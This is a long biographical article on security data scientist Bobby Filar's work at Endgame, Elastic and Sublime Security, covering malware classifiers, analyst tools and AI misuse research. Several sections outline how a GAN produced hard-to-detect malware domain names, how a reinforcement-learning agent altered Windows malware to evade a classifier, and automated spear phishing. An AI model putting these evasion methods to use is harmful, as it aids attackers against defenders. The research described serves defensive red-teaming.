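# Bobby Filar: a career in security data science at Endgame, Elastic and Sublime Security

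## Education, employers and conference work

Bobby Filar is an American machine-learning researcher who builds software that detects cyberattacks. He has worked at three security vendors: Endgame, which protected individual computers and servers; Elastic, the search-software company that bought Endgame in 2019; and Sublime Security, an email security company where he became head of AI. He also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how people might use AI to cause harm. His work returns to the ideas that defenders should attack their own detectors before someone else does, that tools should save analysts time, and that an AI system should act alone only as far as its record justifies.

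Nearly all public information about Filar's career comes from him or his employers. Conference programmes are useful for checking dates and job titles, though speakers usually write their own biographies.

### From communication studies to security

In his *cv*, Filar lists a Bachelor of Science in international communication from Ohio University and graduate studies in security and intelligence at the University of Pittsburgh. He gives no dates for either and lists no degree from Pittsburgh or in computer science.

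The first job on Filar's CV is senior data scientist at the Battelle Memorial Institute, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He worked there from 2011 to 2015 and built a platform that collected and analysed social-media posts and displayed the results. He also modelled how information spreads inside small online communities. Such models use records of who posted or repeated an item, and when, to predict where it will spread next.

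His remaining Battelle project was a model that identified who wrote a piece of source code. Programmers have habits in how they name things, lay out files and choose among equivalent instructions. A model can learn those habits from code whose author is known, then pick the most likely author of an unsigned sample.

Only the last of the three projects has an obvious use in security, since investigators would like to know who wrote a piece of malware. Filar doesn't say in his CV what Battelle wanted it for, or why he left for a security company in 2015. Judging by the Battelle work, the move seems a small change, though the method may have carried over more than the subject. In each project he trained a model to find a pattern in things people had written, and a year after the move he was applying natural language processing (getting software to handle ordinary human language) to Endgame's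 security product. If his Pittsburgh studies came before the job, they suggest an older interest in security.

### Endgame, 2015 to 2019

Endgame sold endpoint security, which is software that watches for and blocks attacks on the individual computers and servers in a network. Its prevention features stopped harmful programs before they could do damage, and its detection and response features recorded activity on each machine so that analysts could find and stop attacks already under way. When Elastic announced its purchase of Endgame, it described the customers as businesses and government agencies, including the US military.

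Filar worked on Endgame's malware classifier, a model that classifies new files as malicious or benign. Engineers train such a model on a very large set of files with known labels. They convert each file into a row of measurements and adjust the model until its predictions match the labels. The trained model then scores a new file using the same measurements, and the product blocks the file if its score is above a chosen cutoff.

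The classifier used static detection, which judges a file from its contents without running it. Filar developed measurements for PE files, the standard format for Windows programs. Static detection can deliver a verdict before a program has done anything, but the model has no data on the program's behaviour. In *Problem child*, an October 2019 talk, Filar argued that models of this kind leave out how a program was started, which can be the only suspicious thing about it.

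A false positive is a harmless file, event or message that a detector flags as malicious. Filar gave an example in a 2018 CyberWire podcast interview, *Three pillars of Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose a vendor trains its model on malware samples that are all Russian and Chinese. The first time an employee downloads a harmless Russian language pack, the model will probably flag it, because Russian appeared only in the malware samples. Even a small error rate can produce many false positives. If a company's machines handle a million harmless files in a day and the detector wrongly flags one in a thousand, the analysts get a thousand false alarms.

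In that interview, he therefore advised buyers to ask vendors where their training data comes from, or at least how many samples it has and how varied they are. He also advised asking how often the vendor retrains its model, because attackers change their methods and a model that isn't retrained becomes outdated.

Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses before an adversary does. A malware classifier's developers can do this by altering real malware until the model fails to detect it, then using the alterations that worked to fix the model. Filar told CyberWire that "the onus is on us", meaning the people who build the detectors, to do this. His list of Endgame projects includes a service that looked for blind spots in the company's own type of classifier.

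On the CV, Filar gives one title for the whole Endgame period, Director of Data Science. Dated biographies show that he reached it late:

| Date | Title at Endgame | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Senior data scientist | PyData DC speaker page |
| May 2018 | Principal data scientist | CyberWire interview |
| August 2019 | Director of data science | ScAINet programme |
| October 2019 | Director of data science | Virus Bulletin programme |

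The promotion to director therefore came after mid-May 2018, so Filar held the post for at most 17 months before Elastic completed the purchase. In *#featured*, a list of selected work, he dates the 2018 report and his paper with Hyrum Anderson, Phil Roth and others on evading malware classifiers to January and February of that year, so he wrote both before he became director. The Battelle entry may likewise show only the last title he held there.

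Filar says that as director he recruited and led a team of data scientists and engineers in several locations, independently monitored machine-learning projects, and reported their progress and problems to stakeholders. He also designed Artemis, an assistant that let analysts query security data in plain English.

### The sale to Elastic

Elastic makes Elasticsearch, a search engine that organisations use to store and search their own data, including security logs. In June 2019 it launched Elastic SIEM (security information and event management), which gathers records from across a network so that analysts can search them in one place. Endgame made software that runs on the machines where attacks happen, and Elastic announced the same month that it would buy the company for $234 million.

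Elastic planned to pay in its own stock, take over the equity awards Endgame had already granted, and repay Endgame's debt, which was then $14 million. Both boards had approved the deal, but it still needed regulators' consent and, because Elastic was a Dutch company, a vote by its shareholders.

Elastic completed the purchase on 8 October at the announced price (Elastic, 2019). It issued about 2.2 million shares, took over Endgame's outstanding options and paid about $27 million in cash. Most of the cash went to repay the bank debt, which had grown to about $20 million by then, and the remaining $7 million or so covered transaction expenses and other items. Endgame's owners were therefore paid overwhelmingly in Elastic shares.

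A week later, on 15 October, Elastic (2019) introduced Elastic Endpoint Security, which was built on Endgame's product and joined to the SIEM. It also began charging customers for the computing resources they used instead of the number of machines protected. Nate Fick, Endgame's chief executive, became general manager of Elastic's security business.

Elastic reported in its launch material that Endgame had stopped 99.7% of malware in a test by AV-Comparatives, an independent laboratory, without any connection to the cloud. Elastic gave no false-positive rate alongside that figure, which matters because a product that blocked every file would score 100%.

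Filar moved across with the business and was senior manager of security data science until 2022. The duties he lists for this job are broader than those he lists as director, although the title sounds lower; companies grade their managers differently. He set the research agenda with other departments, decided what data each project needed, and fixed in advance the performance a model had to reach before it could go ahead. He was also responsible for hiring and reports "3x growth in 18 months", which presumably means that the team tripled. Without a starting number, it is hard to know how much growth that was.

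He still did technical work. He was technical lead of a project to help analysts sort through alerts, and he researched using language models to spot unusual behaviour in records of computer activity. But most of the Elastic entry on his CV is about choosing and running projects, whereas most of the Endgame entry lists things he designed.

### Sublime Security, from 2022

In 2022 Filar joined Sublime Security as head of data science, where he worked on classifying email messages instead of files and running programs. His early projects included image recognition to detect fake login pages and messages that imitate a known brand, a language model to identify what a sender wanted, and a classifier for documents carrying malicious macros (small programs embedded in office files). He also had to consider cost because the models had to run on millions of emails a day.

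His title later changed from head of data science to head of AI. His undated CV and older home page still list the earlier title. The new one appears on his 2026 website and on Sublime Security's page about him, *Bobby Filar*, so the change came after he joined in 2022 and no later than 2026.

His change of title may reflect a shift in his work. Of the articles Sublime lists under his name, the three from 2023 and 2024 are about models that detect phishing and score messages. The five since September 2025 are mostly about AI agents, which are language models that use tools to work through a task in several steps, and about how to test and restrain them. The new title fits this shift, but without a date for the change the link is a guess, and Sublime may simply have renamed the job.

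Filar probably still held the post in December 2026, but this is unconfirmed. The latest dated evidence of him at Sublime is an article from 30 June 2026, and the company's page describes him in the present tense as head of AI.

### Talks and papers

Filar has spoken at conferences for programmers, academics and security professionals, and more recently on podcasts. The table lists authorship and presentation separately because a conference paper's author may not have presented it.

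| Date | Event | Subject | Filar's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | PyData DC | "Bot or Not? The Illusion of Intelligence" | Speaker |
| 2016 | AISec | *DeepDGA*, a paper with Hyrum Anderson and Jonathan Woodbridge | Co-author; speaker unconfirmed |
| 12 July 2017 | SOUPS workshop, Santa Clara | Artemis | First author; speaker unconfirmed |
| 12 August 2019 | ScAINet | TreeHuggr, a method for finding weak spots in classifiers | Speaker |
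| 2 October 2019 | Virus Bulletin | ProblemChild, a tool for spotting suspicious chains of programs | Speaker |
| 22–24 October 2025 | CAMLIS, Arlington | Testing detection rules written by language models | Second author; speaker unconfirmed |
| May 2026 | AKJ AI Security Summit | "Trust, Then Autonomy" | Speaker |
| May 2026 | *Risky Business* #837 | Evaluating AI agents in security | Podcast guest |

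The evidence is strongest for talks where the organisers published a programme listing Filar as the only speaker. PyData's speaker page, *Bobby Filar*, lists a 45-minute session. USENIX's *ScAINet '19 Conference Program* (2019) lists him alone for TreeHuggr, and Virus Bulletin did the same for ProblemChild seven weeks later. The evidence for the two 2026 appearances is Filar's own list, *Talks & News*, which also includes a 2025 interview about email bombing, in which attackers flood a victim's inbox as a way into an organisation.

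Filar, Seymour and Park described the Artemis system in *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper for a workshop on the people who do security work, part of the SOUPS conference on usable privacy and security. It is less certain that Filar gave the talk himself. He was the first author, and first authors often speak, but USENIX lists all three authors without identifying the speaker.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) was a paper at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Anna Bertiger was the first of its seven authors and Filar the second. The conference allowed one presenter per talk and could give an accepted submission a poster instead (CAMLIS, 2025). In *CAMLIS 2025*, Filar (2025) says that the conference accepted the paper, but not that he presented it. He gives the date as September, a month before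 the meeting.

*ProblemChild* was also presented at CAMLIS in 2019, but its catalogue entry doesn't name the presenter. Filar's list of talks begins in 2025, so it has no information about his work at AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security.

### The AI Village at DEF CON

DEF CON is an annual hacker convention, and volunteers run its "villages", which are areas devoted to a single subject. In the May 2018 interview Filar said he was on a committee setting up a village for artificial intelligence that summer. He wanted visitors of any background to see demonstrations of AI used for good and for harm, and to hear from people who worked with it every day.

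Filar was one of several organisers of AI Village, which credits Sven Cattell, then also a data scientist at Endgame, with founding it in 2018. In a recording of the opening session, Filar appeared among the core team as the volunteers introduced themselves. He used his turn to promote the capture-the-flag contest, in which players solve technical puzzles for points, and to invite newcomers to talk to the volunteers. The organisers had prepared about 50 puzzles and believed nobody had run such a contest on AI before. They had also received about 50 proposals for talks, more than they had time to schedule.

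Filar also sat on a panel there, advertised as "(Responsible?) Offensive Machine Learning" (AI Village, 2018). The panellists were to discuss what the worst uses of machine learning would look like in practice and what ethical limits should apply to researchers who build such attacks.

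## Attacking malware detectors and warning of AI misuse, 2016 to 2018

Between 2016 and 2018, Filar and his colleagues wrote two papers in which they attacked detectors like those Endgame built. Both papers belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs made to fool a model and of defences against them. The subject matters in security because attackers always have a reason to fool the model.

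### The case for attacking one's own detector

Filar and two Endgame colleagues, Hyrum Anderson and Phil Roth, argued that a detector's makers should red-team it before attackers do and then retrain it on whatever gets through, a step researchers call adversarial training. Filar told CyberWire that altered malware may no longer look like the original but is just as harmful, so the model should be trained on the altered version too.

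Anderson made the case most often in public. "All machine learning models have blind spots. All of them," he said in Dark Reading's *Using AI to Break Detection Models*. SecurityWeek's report on his work noted that attackers can exploit the same blind spots that defenders find and fix. In the abstract for a 2017 talk, kept in InfoconDB's *Bot vs. Bot for Evading Machine Learning Malware Detection*, Anderson called retraining a simple and powerful idea but said that doing it correctly was "as much art as it is science".

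Anderson was Endgame's principal data scientist in August 2016, when SecurityWeek covered an early version of the argument. A year later he was the company's technical director of data science. He later joined Microsoft, where he helped start the AI Red Team, and then Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco bought, according to Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson*. He also co-founded the CAMLIS conference.

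Roth was a senior data scientist at Endgame in May 2018, when he appeared on *Episode 9* (2018) of Cyentia's security podcast. He later became a principal data scientist at Elastic, then moved to CrowdStrike, another endpoint security company. A third colleague, Jonathan Woodbridge, worked on malicious domain names. *Predicting Domain Generation Algorithms with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Woodbridge, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) describes a neural network for detecting them.

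Anderson and Roth (2018) released *EMBER*, this group's best-known dataset, with measurements from 1.1 million Windows programs so that outside researchers could train and compare malware classifiers. Filar was not an author. Academic papers had cited EMBER more than 700 times by September 2025, according to CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025), which introduced a harder successor because the original was too easy for classifiers.

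### DeepDGA

Malware on an infected computer often has to contact its operator's server for instructions. Defenders can easily block a single web address, so many malware families use a domain generation algorithm, which computes hundreds or even tens of thousands of new domain names a day from a starting value that the operator also knows. Because the operator needs to register only one of these names, defenders have to block them all.

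A detector can help by judging whether a domain name looks computer-generated, which is fairly easy when the algorithm strings letters together at random. In *DeepDGA*, Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar (2016) asked what would happen if a neural network learned to produce realistic names, and whether a detector could then learn from them.

They began with a network that compressed the names of a million popular websites into short rows of numbers and rebuilt the names from them. They then split it in two to make a generative adversarial network. The compressing half became a detector, and the rebuilding half became a generator that turned 20 random numbers into a new name. In each round of training, the detector learned to tell real names from generated ones, and the generator then adjusted its output until the detector classified it as real.

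Generators trained this way can get stuck repeating one successful output. To prevent that, the researchers kept showing names from earlier rounds to the detector, which forced the generator to find new ones. After three rounds, it produced names such as "gyldles" and "laner", and further rounds made little difference.

The researchers tested the names on a separate detector, because a generator that fools the model it was trained against may not fool others. The detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used measurements chosen by people, such as a name's length and its ratio of vowels to consonants. They trained it on real names and on names from ten existing malware families and DeepDGA. It caught 48% of DeepDGA's names, compared with 85% for pykspa, the next hardest family to detect.

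In the text, they describe this as a 25-fold improvement in avoiding detection, with one name in two getting through instead of one in 50, but their table doesn't support that figure. The detector missed 52% of DeepDGA's names and 15% of those from pykspa, the hardest existing family to detect, so DeepDGA's names got through about three and a half times as often.

The more important test for defenders was whether training on DeepDGA's names would help a detector recognise malware that wasn't in its training data. For each of the ten families, the researchers trained the random forest on the other nine and measured how many of the missing family's names it caught. They then repeated the test with 10,000 DeepDGA names added to the training data. Each time, they set the detector to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate names, so it couldn't improve its score just by flagging more names.

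Detection rose by one to four points for four families, stayed the same for four and fell for two. The paper reports an average rise from 68% to 70%, but its ten rows average about 82% before and 83% after. Either way the gain was small, and the researchers gave no margin of error. They also warned that names made to resemble real ones could increase false positives if a defender trained on them carelessly.

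DeepDGA therefore supported the first half of the argument much better than the second. An automated attacker found a large blind spot in the detector, but training the detector on the attacker's output barely improved its detection of other malware.

### A trained attacker against a malware classifier

Filar next attacked a classifier for Windows programs. This was a harder target because a program has to keep working after the attacker changes it, while almost any string of permitted characters will do as a domain name. He and his Endgame colleagues worked with Anant Kharkar and David Evans of the University of Virginia. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the results.

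In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Here the agent received a malicious file and could make up to ten changes to it, from a fixed set meant to leave the file's behaviour intact. After each change the classifier labelled the file malicious or benign, and the agent earned a reward only when the label was benign. It received no score and no details of how the classifier worked. Filar compared the agent to a student trying to get into a bar, who fails with a hat, nearly succeeds with a beard, and gets past the bouncer with a fake ID.

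The classifier was trained on 100,000 files and caught about 90% of malware while flagging about 1% of harmless files. The researchers trained a separate agent on each of four collections of malware, then tested it on 200 files that neither the agent nor the classifier had seen. For comparison, they made changes at random.

| Malware collection | Evasion by the trained agent | Evasion by random changes |
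|---|---|---|
| VirusShare (mixed malware) | 24% | 23% |
| Ransomware | 12% | 9% |
| Virut | 10% | 9% |
| BrowseFox (adware) | 19% | 18% |

The classifier clearly had blind spots, but training the agent did little to help find them. Its largest lead was three percentage points, on ransomware. That is six files out of 200, or possibly fewer, because the researchers counted only files that the classifier had flagged before any changes. The agent did usually need fewer changes to succeed.

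Random changes also helped malware evade commercial antivirus engines. The researchers submitted altered files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of these engines. For the mixed malware, the median number of engines that flagged a file fell from 54 of 65 to 26 after the agent's changes and to 16 after random ones. The researchers noted that these engines are not the vendors' full products.

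Other researchers had reported evasion rates of 50% to 100%, though their attackers usually knew more about the model. Anderson and colleagues defended their lower rates by arguing that real attackers often see only the model's verdict, which is a fair reason for the set-up. They also suggested that defenders could use the agent to harden a classifier if the agent was at least as capable as real attackers, but that is hard to assume when it barely beat chance.

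To test adversarial training, they added 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the classifier's training data and ran the same agent against the new version. Evasion fell from 12% to 8%. They described this as a drop of a third, which amounts to at most about eight files. The agent had learned its tactics against the old classifier, whereas a real attacker would keep probing the new one. They didn't measure how well that would work.

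Anderson and colleagues also reported that when they ran ten of the evasive files from the mixed collection, only eight worked properly. Some malware already breaks the rules of the file format, and editing can damage it. Ten files are too few for a reliable rate, but if a fifth of all the evasive files were broken, the 24% in the table would be nearer 19%. Filar's list of publications still describes the changes as "non-breaking".

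The other problem affects the retraining result. The software that edited the files left recognisable traces in them, so a classifier trained on them may learn to recognise the editing software instead of malware. The fall from 12% to 8% may partly reflect those traces. The researchers warned that a defender could end up poisoning its own training data this way, and they strongly advised anyone continuing the work to investigate both problems. Endgame later co-sponsored a contest, described in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, in which altered malware counted only if it still worked.

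### *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which Filar co-wrote, came out a month after the evasion study and was meant for a much wider audience. It covered misuse that was already possible or plausible within five years. Its 26 authors are listed in order of contribution, with Filar tenth and Anderson eleventh. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. Neither man is on the list of participants, which fits Filar's account to CyberWire that the organisers brought them both in to contribute to the cybersecurity part.

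The authors divided the threats into three domains:

- Digital security covers attacks on computer systems, such as automated hacking and phishing, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
- Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, including crashes that an attacker causes by interfering with a self-driving car.
- Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video.

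Much of their reasoning about digital attacks rests on a trade-off. An attacker can send a crude message to millions of people or research one person and write a convincing message, but the second takes skilled labour. If software can do the research and writing, the attacker no longer has to choose. More people could then carry out tailored attacks, including against victims who were once not worth the effort.

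The report made four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers on preventing misuse.
2. AI researchers should take seriously that their work can serve harmful ends, let that influence what they study, and warn the people concerned when they foresee a harmful use.
3. The field should borrow good practice from areas with more experience of the problem, such as computer security.
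4. More kinds of people should take part in the discussion.

Red-teaming was the authors' main example of a practice to borrow. Filar and Anderson had been arguing for it at Endgame, although the workshop participants had already called it clearly valuable.

The digital security chapter cites both of their attack papers as evidence that AI could learn to evade detection, but it overstates the first one's results. According to the report, people and machines could not distinguish DeepDGA's names from legitimate ones. The 2016 paper describes no test with people, and a detector trained specifically on DeepDGA's names missed only about one in 14.

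The report also raised the question of whether some research, including work on adversarial machine learning like Filar's, should go through a risk assessment before publication. In January, Filar and his co-authors had published the code for their attack so that other researchers could test their own classifiers. Brundage and colleagues left the question open and stressed the benefits of openness. In the CyberWire interview that May, Filar favored more openness.

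### The CyberWire interview

Filar told CyberWire that nobody had yet found attackers using AI against computer systems. The report made the slightly weaker claim that its authors knew of no publicly documented case, and added that AI-assisted attacks can be difficult to tell from ordinary ones. Filar said criminals had little reason to try anything harder because simple attacks still worked. He expected that to change as defenders used machine learning to block them.

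He also thought AI was quickly becoming easier to misuse. People could learn the ideas from free courses, build a model with a dozen lines of code, or download one that was already trained. His example was a video in which the comedian Jordan Peele made Barack Obama appear to speak Peele's script. Filar said a person could go from an idea to a piece of political propaganda and be "done before lunch".

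Filar pointed to existing practices in computer security as a model for the rest of AI. Researchers report flaws to the people responsible for the software, some companies pay for such reports, and organisations red-team their own systems. He called disclosure "reasonably effective" and didn't claim that his field had solved the problem. He said co-authors who worked on physical and political security had been interested in these practices.

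He thought security products should also explain their verdicts, so that a customer could ask "why did you call this binary bad?" and get an answer. He expected vendors to take this more seriously within 12 to 18 months. By August 2019, his USENIX biography described a year of work on measures of confidence and explainability for malware alerts.

He suggested that buyers ask vendors where their data came from, how often they retrained, what kinds of model they used, and whether they dropped old data that had stopped being useful. He also said buyers at a trade show should try to find a technical person at the stand. These questions can expose a careless vendor, but buyers would still have to take most of the answers on trust.

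### The phishing figures

To show how few resources an effective attack could take, Filar described an experiment by two researchers at ZeroFOX, a company that analyses social media. Their software read a person's tweets and wrote a message with a link the person might want to click. He recalled that they tried it on "a bunch of their friends" and that the success rate rose from 5–10% to 60–70%.

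The original figures come from *Weaponizing data science for social engineering*, in which John Seymour and Tully reported a success rate of between 30% and 66% on 90 users. They compared it with 5–14% for mass phishing and 45% for targeted messages that people wrote by hand. Filar's figure for the software is close to the top of the reported range, and he left out the comparison with handwritten messages.

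The range is wide because automated programs also open links. In a later version of the study, *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media*, Seymour and Tully (2018) wrote that 30% of the clicks came through Twitter's own web application, and they attributed these to real people. Another 36% came from countries where automated programs were unlikely to operate. The targets were users of a common hashtag, not friends, and the links led harmlessly to Google.

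The later paper also includes a two-hour contest between the software and a person using prepared messages. The software reached 819 people and got at most 275 clicks (about 34%), while the person reached 129 and got at most 49 (about 38%). The software got more clicks because it sent over six times as many messages, not because each one was more persuasive. This fits the misuse report's argument about scale better than Filar's description of a leap in effectiveness.

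### Filar's forecast of AI-assisted evasion

Filar told CyberWire in May 2018 that attackers might start using AI to prepare malware that evades detectors within "twelve to twenty-four months", if they thought it worth the effort. This was a cautious forecast for the time. The misuse report cites a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year.

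Something close to what he described has since happened. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, from the security company Sophos, describes an attacker who used AI to develop tools and test them against endpoint security software, though people still directed the work. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) wrote in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that AI models were already useful to attackers and could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks.

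Filar correctly predicted how attacks would develop, including that attackers would test their attacks on the defender's own product. His timing is harder to judge because neither source dates the first such attack. Criminals could have begun by 2020 without anyone noticing.

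## Tools to reduce analysts' work at Endgame and Elastic

During the same years, Filar also worked on what happens after a detector raises an alert. In a company's security operations centre, analysts read each alert, decide whether it points to a real attack, and pass the serious ones to senior colleagues. Filar and colleagues studied several such teams and reported that analysts spent half of their shift sorting alerts and another quarter opening incident records, but didn't explain how they had measured this.

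An alert often lacks the detail an analyst needs to judge it, so the analyst has to search records from the affected computers, which usually means learning a query language. Many of these analysts had about a year's experience. In the sessions the researchers watched, analysts typically kept two or three browser tabs open, and some copied computer names into a spreadsheet to match up related alerts. Elastic still warns customers that turning on all of its 1,000-plus ready-made detection rules at once can cause alert fatigue.

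### Malicious language processing

Filar's first idea for saving this time was to treat program code as text. He called it "malicious language processing" in an early Endgame blog post, now published by Elastic as *NLP For Security*. He hoped to use methods for analysing human language to work out what a suspicious program does without anyone running it or reading its code.

A disassembler first converts a program into readable instructions, which the software splits into tokens, the equivalent of words. In a program that changes the title of a window, one token might be SetWindowTextA, the name of a Windows function. Another program might use SetWindowTextW, which does the same job with a different character encoding. Stemming, which reduces "walked" and "walking" to "walk", cuts both names to SetWindowText, so a model treats them as one word. The software can then link functions that often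 appear together and look for groups with similar behaviour.

Stemming can discard too much, though. Filar also suggested reducing the instructions JE, JLE and JNZ to JMP. JMP always jumps to another part of the program, while the other three jump only under certain conditions. Merging them is harmless for counting jumps, but it hides some of the program's logic.

Filar wrote that Endgame already used most of these concepts, but he gave no test results, and the more ambitious concepts were still plans. He had no way to label the nouns and verbs of code. He suggested a dictionary of functions with different names but the same purpose, but only as a possible next step. Endgame was working on a list of functions too common to be informative and on a detector for functions that look out of place in harmless code.

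### Artemis

Artemis, a chat assistant, applied language processing to analysts' own questions. Filar designed it with Richard Seymour and Matthew Park after they interviewed and observed four groups of security workers, from a veteran commercial team to a government team with ten newcomers. According to FedScoop's *Air Force cyber analysts will be getting virtual assistants*, Endgame announced Artemis shortly before the RSA security conference in February 2017, as part of a product the US Air Force already used.

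Filar and colleagues used the request "Search processes for the filenames calc.exe;explorer.exe" as an example. A process is a running program. Artemis handles such a request in six steps:

1. It splits the sentence into words.
2. A model trained to recognise names labels calc.exe and explorer.exe as filenames.
3. Artemis replaces each filename with the label ENT-FILE. There are practically endless possible filenames, so this greatly shrinks the vocabulary that the next model has to handle.
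4. Another model, trained on sentences that people had sorted by hand, classifies the request as a process search.
5. Artemis checks whether it has everything a process search requires and asks the analyst for anything missing.
6. It puts the filenames into a database query and sends the query to the relevant computers. Each computer searches its own records and returns only the matches.

Artemis could also stop running programs, so if, in step 4, it mistook a search for an order to kill a process, it might shut down something important. The designers therefore trained it to accept only a narrow range of wording for dangerous actions and had it ask for confirmation. In Elastic's *Artemis*, the launch announcement, Filar stressed that analysts "do not relinquish control", a principle he later had to work out in much more detail for Sublime's AI agents.

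The evidence from users is favourable but limited. In follow-up interviews, users told Endgame's researchers they had learned Artemis quickly and would keep using it. Junior analysts liked building up a complex query through conversation. Several senior analysts were sceptical of a chat window at first but came to use it like a command line. They still preferred their own scripts for jobs such as searching for hundreds of files at once. Filar and colleagues reported no measurements of time saved or of how often Artemis misinterpreted a request. An Endgame spokesperson nevertheless told FedScoop that Artemis let novices work at a similar level to senior analysts.

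Roturier, Schlatter and Silva (2019), researchers at Symantec, a competitor, doubted that experts would tolerate Artemis's follow-up questions. *Bootstrapping a Natural Language Interface to a Cyber Security Event Collection System* describes their alternative, which translates a question into a query in one step. Artemis partly met the objection by letting experts type only the action and its details instead of a full sentence. Neither side had figures to support its view, and the Symantec researchers had not yet given their system to real users.

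Artemis 3.0 fixed a problem that arose when Endgame extended Artemis beyond Windows. Most Windows programs have names ending in .exe, and the original model relied heavily on such endings. Linux programs usually have no ending, so the model couldn't classify "apache" as a program or a user in the request "Search process data for apache on linux endpoints". Elastic's *Going “Deep” With Artemis 3.0* describes the replacement, a neural network that learns which words are used in similar ways and labels a name using the words around it. It was more accurate than the old model and a fiftieth of the size, so Endgame could send customers regular updates. Elastic's *Articles by Bobby Filar* doesn't include this post, and his part in version 3.0 is unclear.

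Filar's CV lists two chatbot patents, from 2019 and 2021, but the numbers he gives are for published applications and don't show that either patent was granted. Artemis responded only when an analyst asked it something, whereas by July 2026 Elastic used AI agents to investigate every alert to its own security team before an analyst opened it. Elastic reported that work which once took 30 minutes now took under three.

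### ProblemChild

Artemis made alerts easier to investigate, but analysts still had too many. Filar's next project, with his Elastic colleague David French, was meant to show analysts fewer events in a more useful order.

It dealt with attackers who "live off the land" by using legitimate programs already on the victim's computer. In 2017, for example, the Petya ransomware used two standard Windows tools to run itself and schedule tasks. Because the files are harmless, the only clue may be which program started which. Microsoft Word, for instance, has little reason to start PowerShell, a tool for running commands. The program that starts another is called the parent, and the one it starts is called the child.

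Security teams usually write a rule for each suspicious pair of programs. This takes expert time, and the rules often flag administrators who use the same tools for ordinary work. In the 2020 paper *ProblemChild*, Filar and French used a trained model instead. It scores each pair from 0 to 1 for how malicious it looks, based on details such as the two programs' names, the text of the command, whether the program has a trusted signature and how long it ran.

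The model learned from data gathered elsewhere, so it can't tell what is normal in a particular company. ProblemChild corrects for this with local prevalence, a measure of how often a parent starts one child compared with its other children on that network. The formula is:

final score = model's score × (1 − local prevalence)

Suppose the model gives two pairs a score of 0.9 each. A rare pair with a prevalence of 0.05 gets a final score of 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855, while a common pair with a prevalence of 0.95 gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.045. ProblemChild also groups linked events and gives each group the score of its most suspicious event. Analysts see only groups that score at least 0.38, with the highest scores first.

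Filar's slides for his 2019 *ProblemChild* talk show a real case in which a harmless chain of Windows programs scored 0.795 before the correction and 0.044 after it.

The formula also means that an attacker can stay off the list by sticking to pairs that administrators use every day, unless another event in the same group scores high enough. Even if the model gives a pair the maximum score of 1 for maliciousness, the final score falls below 0.38 once the local prevalence is above 0.62.

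The results also depend on the threshold. Filar's slides show four groups of events from a simulated attack, with scores of 0.56, 0.48, 0.35 and 0.35. All four pass the threshold he used at the time, 0.27, but the last two would fail the later threshold of 0.38. The model in the paper may have scored these groups differently.

For the main test, Filar and French used recordings of a simulated attack that copied the methods of APT3, a Chinese hacking group. ProblemChild reduced about 50,000 events to 40 groups of roughly four to six events each. Filar's summary for Elastic, *Discovering anomalous patterns based on parent-child process relationships*, implies about 30 slightly larger groups. Either way, an analyst would have around 200 events to read.

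However, the computers in the test had almost no ordinary users, so the attack stood out far more than it would in a working office. ProblemChild also missed several techniques, including remote desktop connections and the creation of a new user account, because it looked only at programs starting other programs. Filar and French acknowledged these limits. They also lacked complete labels for the events, so they couldn't work out what share of the 40 groups were real attacks or what share of the attack they had caught.

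### ProblemChild in Elastic's product

Elastic rebuilt ProblemChild with new training data and a different second stage. According to the company's *ProblemChild* post, a model labels each event malicious or benign, and a second step finds the rarest events among those labeled malicious. Rarity had previously been part of the score. Elastic reported that the model caught 98% of malicious events in its test data and called the false-positive rate "low" without giving a figure.

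Customers can still install the tool. Elastic's *Living off the Land Attack Detection* lists version 3.0.2, which works only with Windows data and requires a Platinum subscription. Elastic tells customers to read a positive result from the model alone as "this could be potentially malicious", and says that without the rarity check, such results produce too many alerts in most large organisations.

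One of Elastic's current rules is good evidence for Filar's view that a model needs to take account of what is normal locally. *Machine Learning Detected a Suspicious Windows Event with a High Malicious Probability* (2023), last updated in October 2026, raises an alert when the model's score is above 0.98, however common the event is. Elastic has had to add a long list of exceptions by hand, for programs such as Slack and the Opera browser, and still tags the rule "Noise: High". One exception covers the pair of Windows programs whose score Filar's formula had cut to 0.044 in 2019. Another covers anything started by PowerShell or the Windows command prompt, the two programs that started the later steps in all four of the attack groups on his slides. This rule would miss those steps, though Elastic's rarity-based rules may still catch such attacks.

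### Correcting false positives after release

Filar worked on the same problem for malware classifiers with Edward Raff and James Holt of the Laboratory for Physical Sciences in Maryland. In *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020), they looked for a way to correct a classifier already running on a customer's computers. Filar and Raff also co-wrote *Automatic Yara Rule Generation Using Biclustering* (2020), on writing malware-detection rules automatically, and a 2021 paper on classifying very large files without using more memory as the files get larger.

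The researchers started from 58 harmless Office documents that Elastic's classifier for malicious macros had flagged. Most came from two financial programs that customers depended on. Customers could add a document to a list of approved files, but the list identified files by a fingerprint that changed whenever someone saved the document. Elastic could not simply raise the classifier's cutoff either, because some of the documents scored close to 100%.

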